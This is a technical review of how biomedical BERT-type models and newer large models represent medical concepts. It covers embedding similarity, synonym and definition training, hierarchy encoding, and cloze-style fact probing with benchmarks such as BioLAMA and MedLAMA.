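The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In BERT-type models, even unrelated terms usually score far above 0 because the vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions, which researchers call anisotropy.

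Suppose a model represented each term with only three numbers, with (9, 3, 0) for the blood pressure drug clonidine, (9, 3, 1) for methyldopa, which is also a blood pressure drug, and (9, 0, 3) for "volcano". The two drugs have a cosine of 0.99. Clonidine and "volcano" have a cosine of 81/90, or 0.90, entirely because all three vectors start with 9. Without that first number, the drugs would score 0.95 and clonidine and "volcano" would score 0. The drugs are the closer pair either way, so a high cosine for an unrelated pair doesn't prove that a model confuses the two terms. It matters more whether related pairs score higher than unrelated ones.

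Masked-word training does little to keep vectors from crowding together. The model uses its final vectors to score every token in the vocabulary. A component shared by all these vectors shifts a given token's score by the same amount in every sentence. The output layer can cancel that shift with a learned constant, so the shared component need not raise the loss.

### Scores of untuned models

*Correlation Is Not Enough*, a June 2026 preprint from a company that models people's health and behavior, measured crowding in three biomedical models before fine-tuning them. It also compared the models' similarity scores with expert ratings of sentence pairs from BIOSSES, the source of BLURB's 20 sentence-similarity test items.

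| Measure | BioBERT | PubMedBERT | BioM-ELECTRA-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine, related pairs within a domain | 0.882 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| Average cosine, unrelated pairs across domains | 0.756 | 0.910 | 0.917 |
| Rank correlation with expert ratings (BIOSSES) | 0.762 | 0.633 | 0.289 |

The preprint reports 0% accuracy for all three models on unrelated pairs, but its target for such pairs was a similarity below 0.35, which no model with crowded vectors could meet. Among its ten example pairs, BioBERT scored the eight related pairs between 0.814 and 0.961, and the two unrelated ones (the gene BRCA1 with low mood, and cortisol with the stock market) 0.762 and 0.773, so a cutoff of 0.8 would sort all ten correctly. But PubMedBERT scored cortisol and the stock market (0.932) higher than DNA methylation and gene silencing (0.924), which are closely related. Ten pairs are too few to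 show how well the models separate related from unrelated terms, and even with the best cutoff the preprint found, the pretrained models reached an F1 of only 72.7%. Their vectors therefore seem to rank some pairs wrongly, as well as being crowded together.

The figures are weak evidence that BioBERT's embeddings are better than PubMedBERT's. The preprint doesn't report how many pairs went into the averages, or how each text's token vectors were combined into one. The method of combining them can matter. Liu, Shareghi and colleagues (2020) tried several in *Self-Alignment Pretraining for Biomedical Entity Representations* and found that the best one varied from model to model. The ELECTRA model doesn't belong in a comparison of untuned models, because its developers had already fine-tuned it to answer questions. PubMedBERT's BIOSSES score later rose to 0.828 with fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning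 data included BIOSSES.

Human ratings of term pairs give no clear winner either. *BioLORD* (Remy, Demuynck and Demeester, 2022) compared untuned models with clinicians' and medical coders' judgments of how similar or related two terms are. Across four sets of ratings, BioBERT did better on two, PubMedBERT on one, and they tied on the other. The rank correlations were all between 0.25 and 0.43. A uniform rise in every cosine can't explain such low values, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the pairs.

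### SapBERT and training on synonyms

SapBERT is PubMedBERT with further training on synonyms. Liu and colleagues took the synonyms from UMLS, which gives all the names of a concept the same identifier. They had 9.7 million English names, including the trade names of drugs. They paired names that share an identifier, such as "hydroxychloroquine" and "Plaquenil", and kept at most 50 pairs per concept, for a total of 11.8 million pairs.

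Each training step uses 256 pairs. The model processes every name on its own, without a sentence around it, and the start marker's final vector represents the name. Many synonyms differ only slightly in spelling and are close together from the start, so the training program searches each batch for hard cases. For a name a, a synonym p and a name n for some other concept, it keeps the three only if

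‖f(a) − f(p)‖ ≥ ‖f(a) − f(n)‖ + 0.2

where f(a) is the vector for a. The wrong name must therefore be closer than the synonym by at least 0.2. The original paper has a misprint in this formula, and *Biomedical Entity Linking for Dutch* (2024) gives the distances correctly. Suppose "Plaquenil" lies 0.9 from "hydroxychloroquine", while "chloroquine", a different drug, lies only 0.4 away. The program would keep this case, since 0.9 is more than 0.6.

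The loss for each name i then has one part that pushes wrong names away and one that pulls synonyms closer:

lossᵢ = (1/α) log(1 + Σₙ exp(α(Sᵢₙ − ε))) + (1/β) log(1 + Σₚ exp(−β(Sᵢₚ − ε)))

S is the cosine similarity between two names, n runs over the wrong names kept for i, and p runs over the synonyms kept for i. Liu and colleagues set α to 2, β to 50 and ε to 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the batch. If "hydroxychloroquine" has a similarity of 0.9 to "chloroquine" and 0.3 to "Plaquenil", the two parts of the loss are 0.59 and 0.20. If training brings these similarities to 0.1 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.19, nearly all of it from the first part. Without the search for hard cases, accuracy on a difficult set of social media terms fell from 67.2% to 52.3%.

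Liu and colleagues gave other models the same synonym training and tested them all on entity linking, counting the nearest name as the model's choice. The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after the training.

| Starting model | NCBI, diseases | BC5CDR, chemicals | MedMentions, mixed | COMETA, social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.6 / 91.6 | 79.8 / 96.1 | 39.6 / 52.5 | 40.4 / 59.5 |
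| BioBERT | 71.3 / 91.0 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 24.2 / 53.0 | 35.9 / 63.3 |
| SciBERT | 85.1 / 91.7 | 94.2 / 96.6 | 42.3 / 50.1 | 45.8 / 64.5 |
| PubMedBERT | 77.8 / 92.0 | 93.0 / 96.5 | 43.9 / 50.8 | 46.8 / 65.9 |

Before any synonym training, PubMedBERT matched 77.8% of the NCBI mentions to the right disease out of nearly 12,000. Its embeddings must have been more informative than their crowding suggests, although a mention spelled much like the official name is easy to match. BioBERT scored below BERT on three of the four sets before the training and above it on all three afterward. A poor nearest-neighbor score may therefore reflect how a model's vectors are arranged more than what information they contain.

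Better evidence comes from a smaller version of the training, in which Liu and colleagues froze PubMedBERT's weights and trained only small added layers, about 1% of the size of the model. This version's accuracy was 90.9% on the NCBI diseases, 96.5% on chemicals and 52.2% on MedMentions, close to or better than the fully trained model's. About a million new weights can't store 9.7 million names, so they must mostly have made existing information easier to reach, such as the spelling of names and what PubMedBERT had learned about them. On the social media sets, where people use their own words for symptoms and drugs, the small version scored 2.4 and 4.8 points lower than the fully trained model.

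Some of the gain doesn't require synonyms. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues' replica of PubMedBERT, which skipped next-sentence prediction, reached 88.5% on the NCBI disease set without synonyms. Much of SapBERT's 14-point gain on that set may therefore make up for a weakness in PubMedBERT's pretraining.

General BERT also scored within half a point of PubMedBERT on the NCBI diseases and on chemicals, so biomedical pretraining adds little on those tests once a model has trained on UMLS. But on COMETA, PubMedBERT led BERT by 6.4 points both before and after that training, so it had apparently learned something from PubMed that a list of synonyms doesn't replace. These tests don't show how SapBERT handles concepts that are new to it, because the databases it searched overlap heavily with its training list. MedMentions uses UMLS itself, and COMETA uses SNOMED CT, one of the sources of UMLS.

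### BioLORD and training on definitions

Synonym training determines where a model places the names of one concept, but does little to determine where it places neighboring concepts. Remy and colleagues give the example of "apyrexial" (free of fever). None of its nearest neighbors in SapBERT has that meaning, which they attribute partly to the model giving too much weight to the negative prefix "a-".

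Their alternative, BioLORD, trains a model to match names with definitions. The vector for "ranitidine" should lie close to the vector for "an H2-antagonist substance frequently used to treat peptic ulcer", and far from the definitions of the other concepts in the batch. Only about 5% of UMLS concepts have a definition, so Remy and colleagues generated descriptions from the relations in UMLS, such as "drug which may treat headache". These generated descriptions make up 85% of the 100 million training pairs. Two headache drugs can share a description, which draws their vectors together even though their names are not synonyms.

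The table gives rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. BioLORD started from a general sentence model that had been trained on a billion pairs of related texts, including PubMed titles and abstracts.

| Ratings | BioBERT | PubMedBERT | SapBERT | General sentence model | BioLORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MayoSRS, relatedness (101 pairs) | 28.2 | 42.5 | 62.5 | 47.1 | 74.7 |
| UMNSRS, relatedness | 25.3 | 25.3 | 47.5 | 43.9 | 54.4 |
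| UMNSRS, similarity | 33.0 | 25.2 | 53.0 | 46.7 | 56.0 |
| EHR-RelB, relatedness (3,630 pairs) | 33.8 | 31.7 | 51.7 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

The general sentence model beat both untuned biomedical models on every set, and beat SapBERT on the largest. Cosine similarity evidently depends heavily on whether a model has been trained to place related texts together. SapBERT and BioLORD aren't evenly matched, because they started from different models. But Remy and colleagues also trained BioLORD from PubMedBERT, and that version scored higher than SapBERT on three of the four sets, including 69.0 to 62.5 on MayoSRS. Training on definitions therefore seems to capture relatedness better than training on synonyms. It doesn't help with entity linking, where BioLORD scored 34.1% on MedMentions and SapBERT 37.6% under a stricter protocol than Liu and colleagues'.

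Both kinds of training can damage other abilities. On SICK, a test of general sentence similarity, SapBERT scored 80.3 after fine-tuning, compared with 86.3 for PubMedBERT. BioLORD's drop was smaller, from its starting model's 90.7 to 89.3. In *BioLORD-2023*, Remy, Demuynck and Demeester (2023) attribute much of this drop to the training, which magnifies the few aspects of meaning that separate concepts at the expense of the rest. Rather than repeat that training, they trained a copy of the starting model to predict the retrained model's concept vectors, compressed to 64 numbers. They also added 400,000 definitions written by GPT-3.5. The new model beat the previous best result on EHR-RelB by 6.1 points, though this gain reflects several changes combined.

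### Viral pneumonia as a kind of pneumonia

Viral pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia, but not the other way around. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can show that the two terms are close but not which is more general. SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records with more than 350,000 concepts, records these "kind of" relations, so it provides the correct answers for testing whether a model captures them.

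Remy and colleagues took the most specific terms in SNOMED CT, those with nothing below them, and found the nearest name to each among the roughly 150,000 names of broader concepts. The nearest name belonged to a direct parent for 20.4% of terms with BioBERT, 17.9% with PubMedBERT, 29.1% with SapBERT, 31.1% with the general sentence model and 37.0% with BioLORD. The untuned models do far better than chance, but word overlap could explain some of this, because a parent's name often appears inside the child's, as "pneumonia" does in "viral pneumonia". BioLORD's lead is partly due to its training descriptions, many of which contain the name of a broader concept.

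More recent results suggest that untuned models do worst on fine distinctions. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, tested frozen BioBERT on ICD, the classification that hospitals use to code diagnoses. They averaged the token vectors of each code's description and checked whether a code was closer to its parent than to unrelated codes. Accuracy was 85.1% at the broadest level and 58.6% at the finest. They attribute the decline to rare codes, and accuracy at the finest level was lower for rarer codes. However, they measured frequency in hospital records, whereas BioBERT was trained on research papers.

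Their remedy adds each code's BioBERT vector to those of all its ancestors in the classification. In a separate test of identifying whether one code is an ancestor of another, this raised the F1 from 43.4 to 69.2. BioBERT's weights never changed, so the whole gain came from looking up the ancestors. SapBERT scored 67.1 with no training aimed at hierarchy. Part of its lead over BioBERT alone may come from its vectors being less crowded together, because the test applied one cutoff to all pairs.

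### Training a model on the hierarchy

He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders*, retrained sentence models so that their vectors would represent direction as well as closeness. Their method, the Hierarchy Transformer, measures distance in hyperbolic space, where distances grow rapidly towards the edge of a ball. The many specific concepts can then spread out near the edge, with the few general ones near the center. For a concept e, its parent e⁺ and a concept e⁻ that is not its parent, training minimizes the sum of two losses:

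clustering loss = max(d(e, e⁺) − d(e, e⁻) + α, 0)

centering loss = max(‖e⁺‖ − ‖e‖ + β, 0)

Here d is hyperbolic distance, ‖e‖ is the distance of e from the center, and α and β are fixed margins. The clustering loss draws viral pneumonia towards pneumonia and away from, say, bacterial pneumonia. The centering loss moves pneumonia closer to the center than viral pneumonia. To judge whether a is a kind of b, the method computes

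score = −(d(a, b) + λ(‖b‖ − ‖a‖))

with λ chosen on validation data. In a model trained on everyday nouns, "berry" and "fruit" were 6.72 apart, with "berry" 16.6 from the center and "fruit" 15.3. If λ is 1, "a berry is a kind of fruit" scores −5.42 and the reverse scores −8.02, so the score distinguishes the two directions.

He and colleagues tested the method on SNOMED CT by mixing each true pair with ten false ones. The false parents were either random concepts or mainly siblings of the child concept, such as bacterial pneumonia for viral pneumonia. They started from a small general sentence model rather than a biomedical one.

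| Model | F1, random false parents | F1, mainly siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Before hierarchy training | 0.297 | 0.213 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same relations | 0.888 | 0.743 |
| Hierarchy Transformer | 0.954 | 0.899 |

These scores understate how much of the hierarchy the model encoded beforehand, because He and colleagues tested the untrained model differently. They compared a sentence of the form "viral pneumonia is a pneumonia" with a version that had a blank in place of the last term, and a model could encode the hierarchy and still fail that test. Ordinary fine-tuning also produced most of the gain, so hyperbolic space accounts for only the remainder, which was larger when the false parents were siblings.

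Dilworth, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries*, set a more realistic task in which most of the phrases have no equivalent in SNOMED CT. For "cold-induced tingling in fingers", the best answer is "paresthesia of finger", but the broader "paresthesia" is also correct. The table gives mean reciprocal rank (× 100), first counting only the nearest parent as correct, then also counting ancestors up to four levels above it.

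| Method | Questions from medical benchmarks (100 queries) | Findings, drugs and procedures (167) | Diseases (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (TF-IDF) | 4 / 5 | 9 / 10 | 12 / 13 |
| SapBERT | 14 / 15 | 25 / 26 | 38 / 39 |
| Hierarchy Transformer, distance only | 13 / 17 | 21 / 27 | 27 / 35 |
| Hierarchy Transformer, full score | 14 / 24 | 11 / 54 | 11 / 46 |

SapBERT finds the nearest parent at least as well as the Hierarchy Transformer, and its wide lead over keyword matching shows that it uses more than shared words. When broader answers also count as correct, SapBERT gains almost nothing, while the Hierarchy Transformer gains a great deal, mainly when its score includes the distance from the center. On findings, drugs and procedures, the Hierarchy Transformer scores 27 without that distance, about the same as SapBERT's 26, and 54 with it. SapBERT therefore most clearly lacks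 a measure of how general a concept is. However, the Hierarchy Transformer's full score, which includes this measure, often ranks a distant ancestor above the nearest parent. The query sets are small, nearly all the disease queries also appear in the middle set, and one person annotated the first set.

Hierarchy training can help a model recognize medical relations that weren't in its training data. He and colleagues trained the same starting model on WordNet, a general English dictionary database with only 605 entries under "disease", and then tested it on a disease classification with more than 10,000. Training raised F1 from 0.389 to 0.704 when the false parents were random, and from 0.235 to 0.566 when they were siblings. The model can't have learned most of those disease relations from WordNet. It probably learned a general way to judge whether one term is a kind of another, and applied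 it either to what it already knew about the diseases or to the words their names share. A test restricted to diseases whose names share no words with their parents' names would help distinguish these two explanations.

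## Testing factual knowledge with fill-in-the-blank prompts

The distance between two vectors can show that a model associates zanamivir with influenza, but not whether it encodes the drug as a treatment for the disease or a cause of it. Cloze prompts test for the relation itself. In 2021, two research groups used them to test biomedical models on tens of thousands of database facts. The models did better than BERT but still gave few correct answers, and they often gave the same answer whatever the prompt was about. Later tests suggest that the format missed some of what these models had learned and also let them get some answers right without knowing the fact.

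### From a database entry to a prompt

Biomedical databases store facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (influenza, drug used for treatment, zanamivir). To test a model on these facts, researchers write a sentence template for each relation and insert each subject in turn. In *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021) did this for 36 relations with the help of domain experts. One prompt is "The standard treatment for patients with influenza is a drug such as ____", and an answer is correct if the database lists it for influenza.

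BERT fills each blank with a single token, but most drug names need several. In BioLAMA, the test set that Sung and colleagues built, the correct answers average 4.52 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. Because the answer's length isn't given, their program tries different numbers of blanks, up to ten. Each time, it fills the blank where the model gives a token the highest probability, then runs the model again with that token in place, until no blanks remain. Suppose a tokenizer splits zanamivir into "zan", "ami" and "vir". The model might start by putting "vir" in the last blank, because many antiviral drugs end that way, and then use it to choose the other two tokens. The program never revises a token after filling a blank, so an early mistake makes the whole name wrong.

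A handwritten prompt may also happen to suit one model better than another. OptiPrompt, a method that Sung and colleagues borrowed from general-domain research, replaces the template's words with vectors v₁ … vₙ that don't have to match any real words. The vectors start as the embeddings of the handwritten prompt, and training adjusts them to minimize

loss = −Σ log P(correct object | subject, v₁ … vₙ)

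over a set of training facts. The model's own weights stay frozen. BioLAMA reserves 40% of its facts for this training, 10% for choosing the best version of the prompt and 50% for the test.

With a learned version of the influenza prompt, Bio-LM's top five answers were zanamivir, interferon, peramivir, "oseltamivir or peramivir" and doxycycline. Zanamivir and peramivir treat influenza. The fourth answer contains two suitable drugs but can't match a database entry for either, and doxycycline is an antibiotic, which doesn't work on viruses. For cryptosporidiosis, an intestinal infection caused by a single-celled parasite, the model's answers were drugs against worms and fungi, which suit the general kind of illness but not this particular disease.

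### BioLAMA's scores and the most common answer

BioLAMA contains about 49,000 triples. About 22,000 come from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD), which records how chemicals affect genes and diseases, 21,000 from UMLS, and 6,000 from Wikidata, a general public database. Sung and colleagues removed facts whose answer appears in the subject, such as "iron" for "iron deficiency". They counted a prompt as correct at top 1 if the model's first answer was in the database, and at top 5 if any of its first five answers was.

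The table gives top-1 and top-5 accuracy as percentages. The first row shows the top-1 accuracy of always giving the most common answer for each relation.

| Model and prompt | CTD | UMLS | Wikidata | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 11.13 | 9.67 | 5.76 | 8.85 |
| BERT, handwritten | 0.06 / 1.20 | 0.82 / 1.99 | 1.16 / 6.04 | 0.68 / 3.08 |
| BERT, learned | 3.56 / 6.97 | 1.44 / 3.65 | 3.29 / 8.13 | 2.76 / 6.25 |
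| BioBERT, handwritten | 0.42 / 3.25 | 1.16 / 3.82 | 3.67 / 11.20 | 1.75 / 6.09 |
| BioBERT, learned | 4.82 / 9.74 | 5.08 / 13.28 | 4.21 / 12.91 | 4.70 / 11.98 |
| Bio-LM, handwritten | 1.77 / 7.30 | 3.44 / 8.88 | 11.97 / 25.92 | 5.72 / 14.03 |
| Bio-LM, learned | 2.99 / 10.19 | 8.25 / 20.19 | 10.60 / 25.15 | 7.28 / 18.51 |

(The paper prints 0.86 as BERT's average with handwritten prompts, but the three scores average 0.68.)

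Biomedical pretraining helps with both kinds of prompt. Bio-LM also does better than BioBERT on average, which Sung and colleagues attribute to Bio-LM's biomedical vocabulary. The results for treatments fit this explanation. With the handwritten prompt, Bio-LM's first answer was a correct drug for 22.5% of diseases, compared with 1.1% for BioBERT. Both models learned from PubMed, so this large gap probably has much to do with BioBERT having to build drug names from more fragments, although the models also differ in design and training.

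On CTD and UMLS, always guessing the most common answer would be right more often than any model's first answer. On Wikidata, only Bio-LM beats that baseline. Sung and colleagues don't report a baseline for five answers, but it could be high. They reduced the most frequent answers in each relation until none was more common than the fifth, so the top five should be about equally common. Always listing those five could be right up to 44% of the time if few prompts had more than one of them as a correct answer. Bio-LM's score of 18.51% is therefore weak evidence of stored facts.

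Learned prompts raise the average for every model, though not Bio-LM's score on Wikidata. Some of the gain comes from learning how the databases phrase their answers. On one UMLS relation linking diseases to genes, Bio-LM's top-1 score rose from 0 with the handwritten prompt to 14.4% with the learned one. Its answers with the learned prompt mostly end in "gene", as the database's entries do. It correctly gave "DICER1 gene" for DICER1 syndrome, but it also gave "GM1 gene" for GM1 gangliosidosis, where GM1 is a fatty molecule and the gene responsible is GLB1. Copying part of the disease's name and adding "gene" would produce both answers. The filter for answers contained in the subject doesn't catch this shortcut, because the full phrase "DICER1 gene" does not appear in "DICER1 syndrome".

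Sung and colleagues also tested BEST, a search tool that finds biomedical names in PubMed articles matching a query. It averaged 5.21% at top 1 and 11.56% at top 5, below Bio-LM with learned prompts but about the same as BioBERT. For drugs used in treatment, it beat every model at top 5, with 47.2% against Bio-LM's best of 39.8%.

### Prompt bias and synonym variance

Many of Bio-LM's answers hardly depended on the prompt's subject. On prompts about which protein a chemical makes more active, its first answer was ESR1, an estrogen receptor, for all four chemicals that Sung and colleagues list. On prompts about symptoms, it repeatedly answered "headache" or "pain".

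Sung and colleagues measured this tendency as prompt bias. For each relation, they counted how often the model ranked each answer first across all the real subjects. They then blanked out both the subject and the answer ("The treatment for ____ is ____") and recorded the probability the model gave each answer. Prompt bias is the correlation between these counts and probabilities. Suppose a model answers "pain" for 60% of diseases, "fever" for 30% and "rash" for 10%. If it gives these words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when the disease is missing, its prompt bias is 0.997. All the language models had a prompt bias above 0.6, and BERT's was the highest.

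Some prompt bias is compatible with factual knowledge. If pain is the most common symptom in the database, a model that completed every prompt correctly would often output "pain", and might reasonably predict it even when the prompt omits the disease. High prompt bias is stronger evidence against such knowledge when accuracy is also low, as it is here.

Synonym variance measures how much a model's score changes when prompts use another name for the same thing, such as "joint inflammation" for "arthritis". Sung and colleagues made ten copies of the test, replaced each subject with a randomly chosen synonym, and took the standard deviation of the ten top-5 scores. BERT had the lowest synonym variance, but this doesn't necessarily mean it recognizes synonyms best. A model that answers "pain" for every disease will also answer "pain" for every synonym, so its score won't change. BERT's low accuracy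 left little room for variation too. The measure can miss inconsistency as well, because a model that loses one correct answer and gains another keeps the same score.

### MedLAMA and Contrastive-Probe

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Rewire-then-Probe*, tried to separate what a model has learned from its ability to generate long answers. Their test set, MedLAMA, has 19,000 prompts covering 19 UMLS relations, and only 2.6% of the answers are single tokens. Existing methods ranked a correct answer first for less than 1% of the prompts. Meng and colleagues therefore briefly retrained the model, a step they call Contrastive-Probe, and then had it pick answers from a list of entity names by comparing vectors.

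The retraining uses 10,000 random sentences. The program cuts each sentence in two, so that "Social-distancing largely ____" becomes a question and "reduces coronavirus infections" its answer. The model turns each part into a vector, taken from the start marker, and learns to match the halves. For an opening xᵢ and its true ending xₚ, it minimizes

lossᵢ = −log [exp(cos(f(xᵢ), f(xₚ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ))/τ)]

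where f gives the vector of a text, j runs over the openings and endings in the batch, and τ is 0.03. With so small a τ, slight differences matter a great deal: if the true ending's cosine is 0.1 higher than that of a single rival, the model already gives it a probability of 0.97. The retraining takes less than a minute. Afterwards the model encodes a prompt such as "Elvitegravir may prevent ____", and the nearest entity names are its answers.

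The table lists the percentage correct at top 1 and top 10. The hard set leaves out prompts that share too many words with their answers, such as one with the subject "magnesium chloride" and the answer "magnesium deficiency".

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.95 / 6.96 | 0.67 / 3.27 |
| ClinicalBERT | 1.83 / 8.64 | 0.71 / 5.45 |
| BioBERT | 3.28 / 15.46 | 2.14 / 12.59 |
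| SciBERT | 3.64 / 18.11 | 2.14 / 14.64 |
| PubMedBERT | 5.71 / 24.31 | 4.49 / 21.74 |
| UmlsBERT | 2.94 / 11.64 | 1.80 / 7.75 |
| SapBERT | 7.80 / 30.41 | 5.15 / 26.09 |
| CoderBERT | 8.00 / 26.41 | 6.08 / 22.69 |

PubMedBERT did best among the models pretrained only on text. SapBERT, CoderBERT and UmlsBERT had further training on UMLS, the database that supplied the questions. SapBERT learned only which names are synonyms, so it probably gained from better vectors for the names. CoderBERT also trained on UMLS relations and may have seen some of the tested facts. UmlsBERT scored well below PubMedBERT but above ClinicalBERT, the model it was built from.

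Meng and colleagues argue that retraining helps the models retrieve facts they had already learned. Their strongest evidence is that retraining on ten different samples of PubMed sentences gave similar results, as did retraining on sentences from Wikipedia. This would be unlikely if the models were learning the answers during retraining. PubMedBERT also outperformed BERT after the same procedure, which suggests that the difference comes from pretraining.

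Retraining does teach a model to match the beginning of a sentence to its end, though. The model could use this ability to find names on the same topic without encoding the relation that the prompt states. When Meng and colleagues prompted PubMedBERT for what a post-transplant lymphoproliferative disorder "may have", four of its top five answers were other names for such disorders. Changing "may treat" to "may cause" in the same prompts and checking whether the answers change would help test whether models do this.

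The method also doesn't bring out more from every model. Meng and colleagues ran it on BioLAMA too, where BioBERT's three scores average 0.71% at top 1, compared with 1.75% for handwritten prompts. Bio-LM's average drops from 5.72% to 2.43%. Picking from a list should be easier than spelling out a name, so retraining must have made these models' knowledge harder to reach, at least for this test. PubMedBERT averages 5.91% at top 1 and 20.78% at top 5, and the latter is slightly above Bio-LM's best top-5 score. A ranking based on one kind of probe therefore can't establish which model has learned more.

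To look for differences between layers, Meng and colleagues removed the upper layers before retraining. Removing the top layer of the twelve had little effect, but removing the top three lowered accuracy considerably. The exception was the relation "associated morphology of", on which PubMedBERT did best with only its first three layers, scoring over 15%. Their example prompt for this relation is about "posttraumatic arteriovenous fistula", and the answer is "traumatic arteriovenous fistula". A model could answer this by matching words, so the result doesn't show that the lowest layers store medical facts.

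The answer key, which comes from UMLS, is another source of error. A cell biologist rated the top ten answers to 15 prompts and judged 33 of the 150 fully correct, but UMLS listed only 13 of those 33. The true accuracy may therefore be higher than the benchmark scores, though the rater was generous. For the gene that encodes the protein tuberin, the rater accepted not only PubMedBERT's answer "TSC2 Gene" but also "Tuberin", the name of the protein itself. UMLS also changes from one release to the next, as *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026) shows, so any answer key taken from it reflects only one release.

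### Diseases kept out of training

Fine-tuning can teach a model the answers to a test as well as its format. Alghanmi and colleagues designed DisKnE, the benchmark they used to compare BERT and BioBERT on diseases, to teach only the format. The model reads a description of a patient and the name of a disease, and decides whether the patient probably has that disease. For example, a patient who takes two common cold medicines might have sinus disease.

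Alghanmi and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately for each disease they tested. Before each run, they removed every training example that had the tested disease as its correct answer or mentioned it in the description, searching for all its synonyms in UMLS. The wrong answers were similar diseases that all appear elsewhere in the data, so the model couldn't rule them out for being rare. They also excluded the tested disease's broader and narrower terms in SNOMED CT from the wrong answers, because "heart disease", for example, would not be wrong for a patient with heart failure.

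There were ten wrong diseases for each correct one, so answering "yes" every time gives an F1 of 17. When the models had to infer a disease from medical tests, SciBERT scored 37 and the other three scored 31 or 32. ClinicalBERT scored 17 when it was given the disease's name without the description, so its score of 31 depends on the patient's results. All four models scored 72 to 76 when the description already named the disease and they only had to match it to a synonym or an abbreviation.

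Scores for individual diseases are erratic. When inferring diseases from symptoms, all four models scored 67 on congestive heart failure, but three of them scored 0 on heart failure. Some diseases had only two correct examples, so one answer could change a score a lot. Closely related diseases could also remain in the training data, since removing synonyms of "heart failure" doesn't necessarily remove a narrower diagnosis. DisKnE thus prevents models from directly memorizing the answer, but not from inferring it from similar diseases.

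### Templates and sentences from papers

BERT-type models learn from natural sentences, and a template may be unlike anything in their training text. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, tested 16 models with both templates and natural sentences. For the biomedical part, they took 88,666 sentences about genes and chemicals from PubMed abstracts submitted after the models' training, and blanked out one name in each. For example, "Penicillin is used to treat infections" would become "____ is used to treat infections". To avoid the problem of long answers, they had each model rank a fixed list of names by the average log probability of each name's tokens.

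The models' average top-1 accuracy was 12% on genes and 18% on chemicals, compared with 0.2% on BioLAMA's CTD prompts and 1.1% on its Wikidata prompts. Bioformer, a biomedical model with only 42 million parameters, reached 38% on genes and 43% on chemicals. Models can't reach these scores by repeating a common answer, because the most frequent gene or chemical fills less than 4% of the blanks.

The two kinds of prompt cover different facts in the biomedical comparison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of templates. Shaier and colleagues could match the facts only for general knowledge. On one set of matched facts, average accuracy was 21% with sentences from Wikipedia and 11% with templates, and on another it was 9.4% and 2.5%. The models also repeated answers more often with templates.

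Natural sentences are easier partly because they contain more clues. For example, one prompt says that the ____ gene on chromosome 21 encodes the amyloid precursor protein, and a model could get the answer, APP, from the protein's initials. Shaier and colleagues conclude that natural text gives a better estimate of how much a model knows, but some correct answers may come from such hints.

The choice of prompt mainly changed the rankings below the top places. PubMedBERT, Bioformer and BioM-ELECTRA, all trained only on biomedical text, took the first three places on every biomedical set. BlueBERT, trained further on abstracts and hospital notes, came fourth on the Wikidata templates but twelfth on the sentences about genes. On general facts, RoBERTa-large fell from seventh with natural sentences to twelfth with templates, and Bioformer fell from seventh to fifteenth on another set. Biomedical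 pretraining therefore gives a clear advantage in either format, but differences between the other models are less reliable.

### Tests of larger models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually test large generative models with questions, which avoids having to fill several blanks but lets models use other shortcuts. In *Fact or Guesswork?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned UMLS triples into statements for models to judge true or false. Each true statement came with three false ones, so answering "false" every time would score 75%. GPT models averaged 83%, and Meditron-7B, a small medical model, scored 82%. Meta's Llama 3 models averaged 68% and recognized 39% of the true statements.

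In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) used a test closer to the cloze format. They gave a model the opening "X is a drug used to treat the disease called", followed by each of five diseases in turn, and counted the disease with the highest average token probability as the model's answer. They also tested contraindications, the conditions in which a patient must not take a drug. The largest of five Qwen2.5 models (14 billion parameters) was 18.3 points more accurate than the smallest (0.5 billion) on treatments, but only 5.0 points more accurate on contraindications.

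The format was the same for both kinds of fact, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that the training text does. In a sample of 574 drugs, Wikipedia and PubMed abstracts named 29% of the diseases each drug treats but only 16% of its contraindications. When the researchers supplied a passage that stated the answer, the models used both kinds of fact equally well. *From memorization to generalization* similarly found that models memorized the codes that databases assign to biomedical terms more easily during fine-tuning if those codes appeared more often in the literature.

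In other tests, models answer without being given any choices. In *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases*, six models listed the genes and symptoms of 10,892 rare diseases. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 recalled more than 60% of the gene links, but their symptoms matched the database poorly. Yet a diagnostic program ranked diseases almost as well with the models' symptom lists as with the expert lists. Many of the symptoms must have been close enough to be useful without matching the database exactly, though BioLAMA would have counted them as failures.

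*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) provides the clearest measure of how question format affects current models. It tested 14 models on medical exam questions with and without the answer choices, using another model to judge the answers given without choices. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the choices were removed, with the largest drops in the two medical models. Recognizing an answer is evidently much easier than producing it, although some exam questions may make little sense without their choices. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the choices alone, a possible sign of memorization, but they did just as well on the questions they couldn't reconstruct.

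*SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) found that biomedical models did not consistently outperform general ones on questions about human genes. It suggests that papers and clinical notes contain too little of the detailed gene information that the questions require. The models also differ in size and later training, so this result doesn't contradict the gains from biomedical text in BERT-type models.

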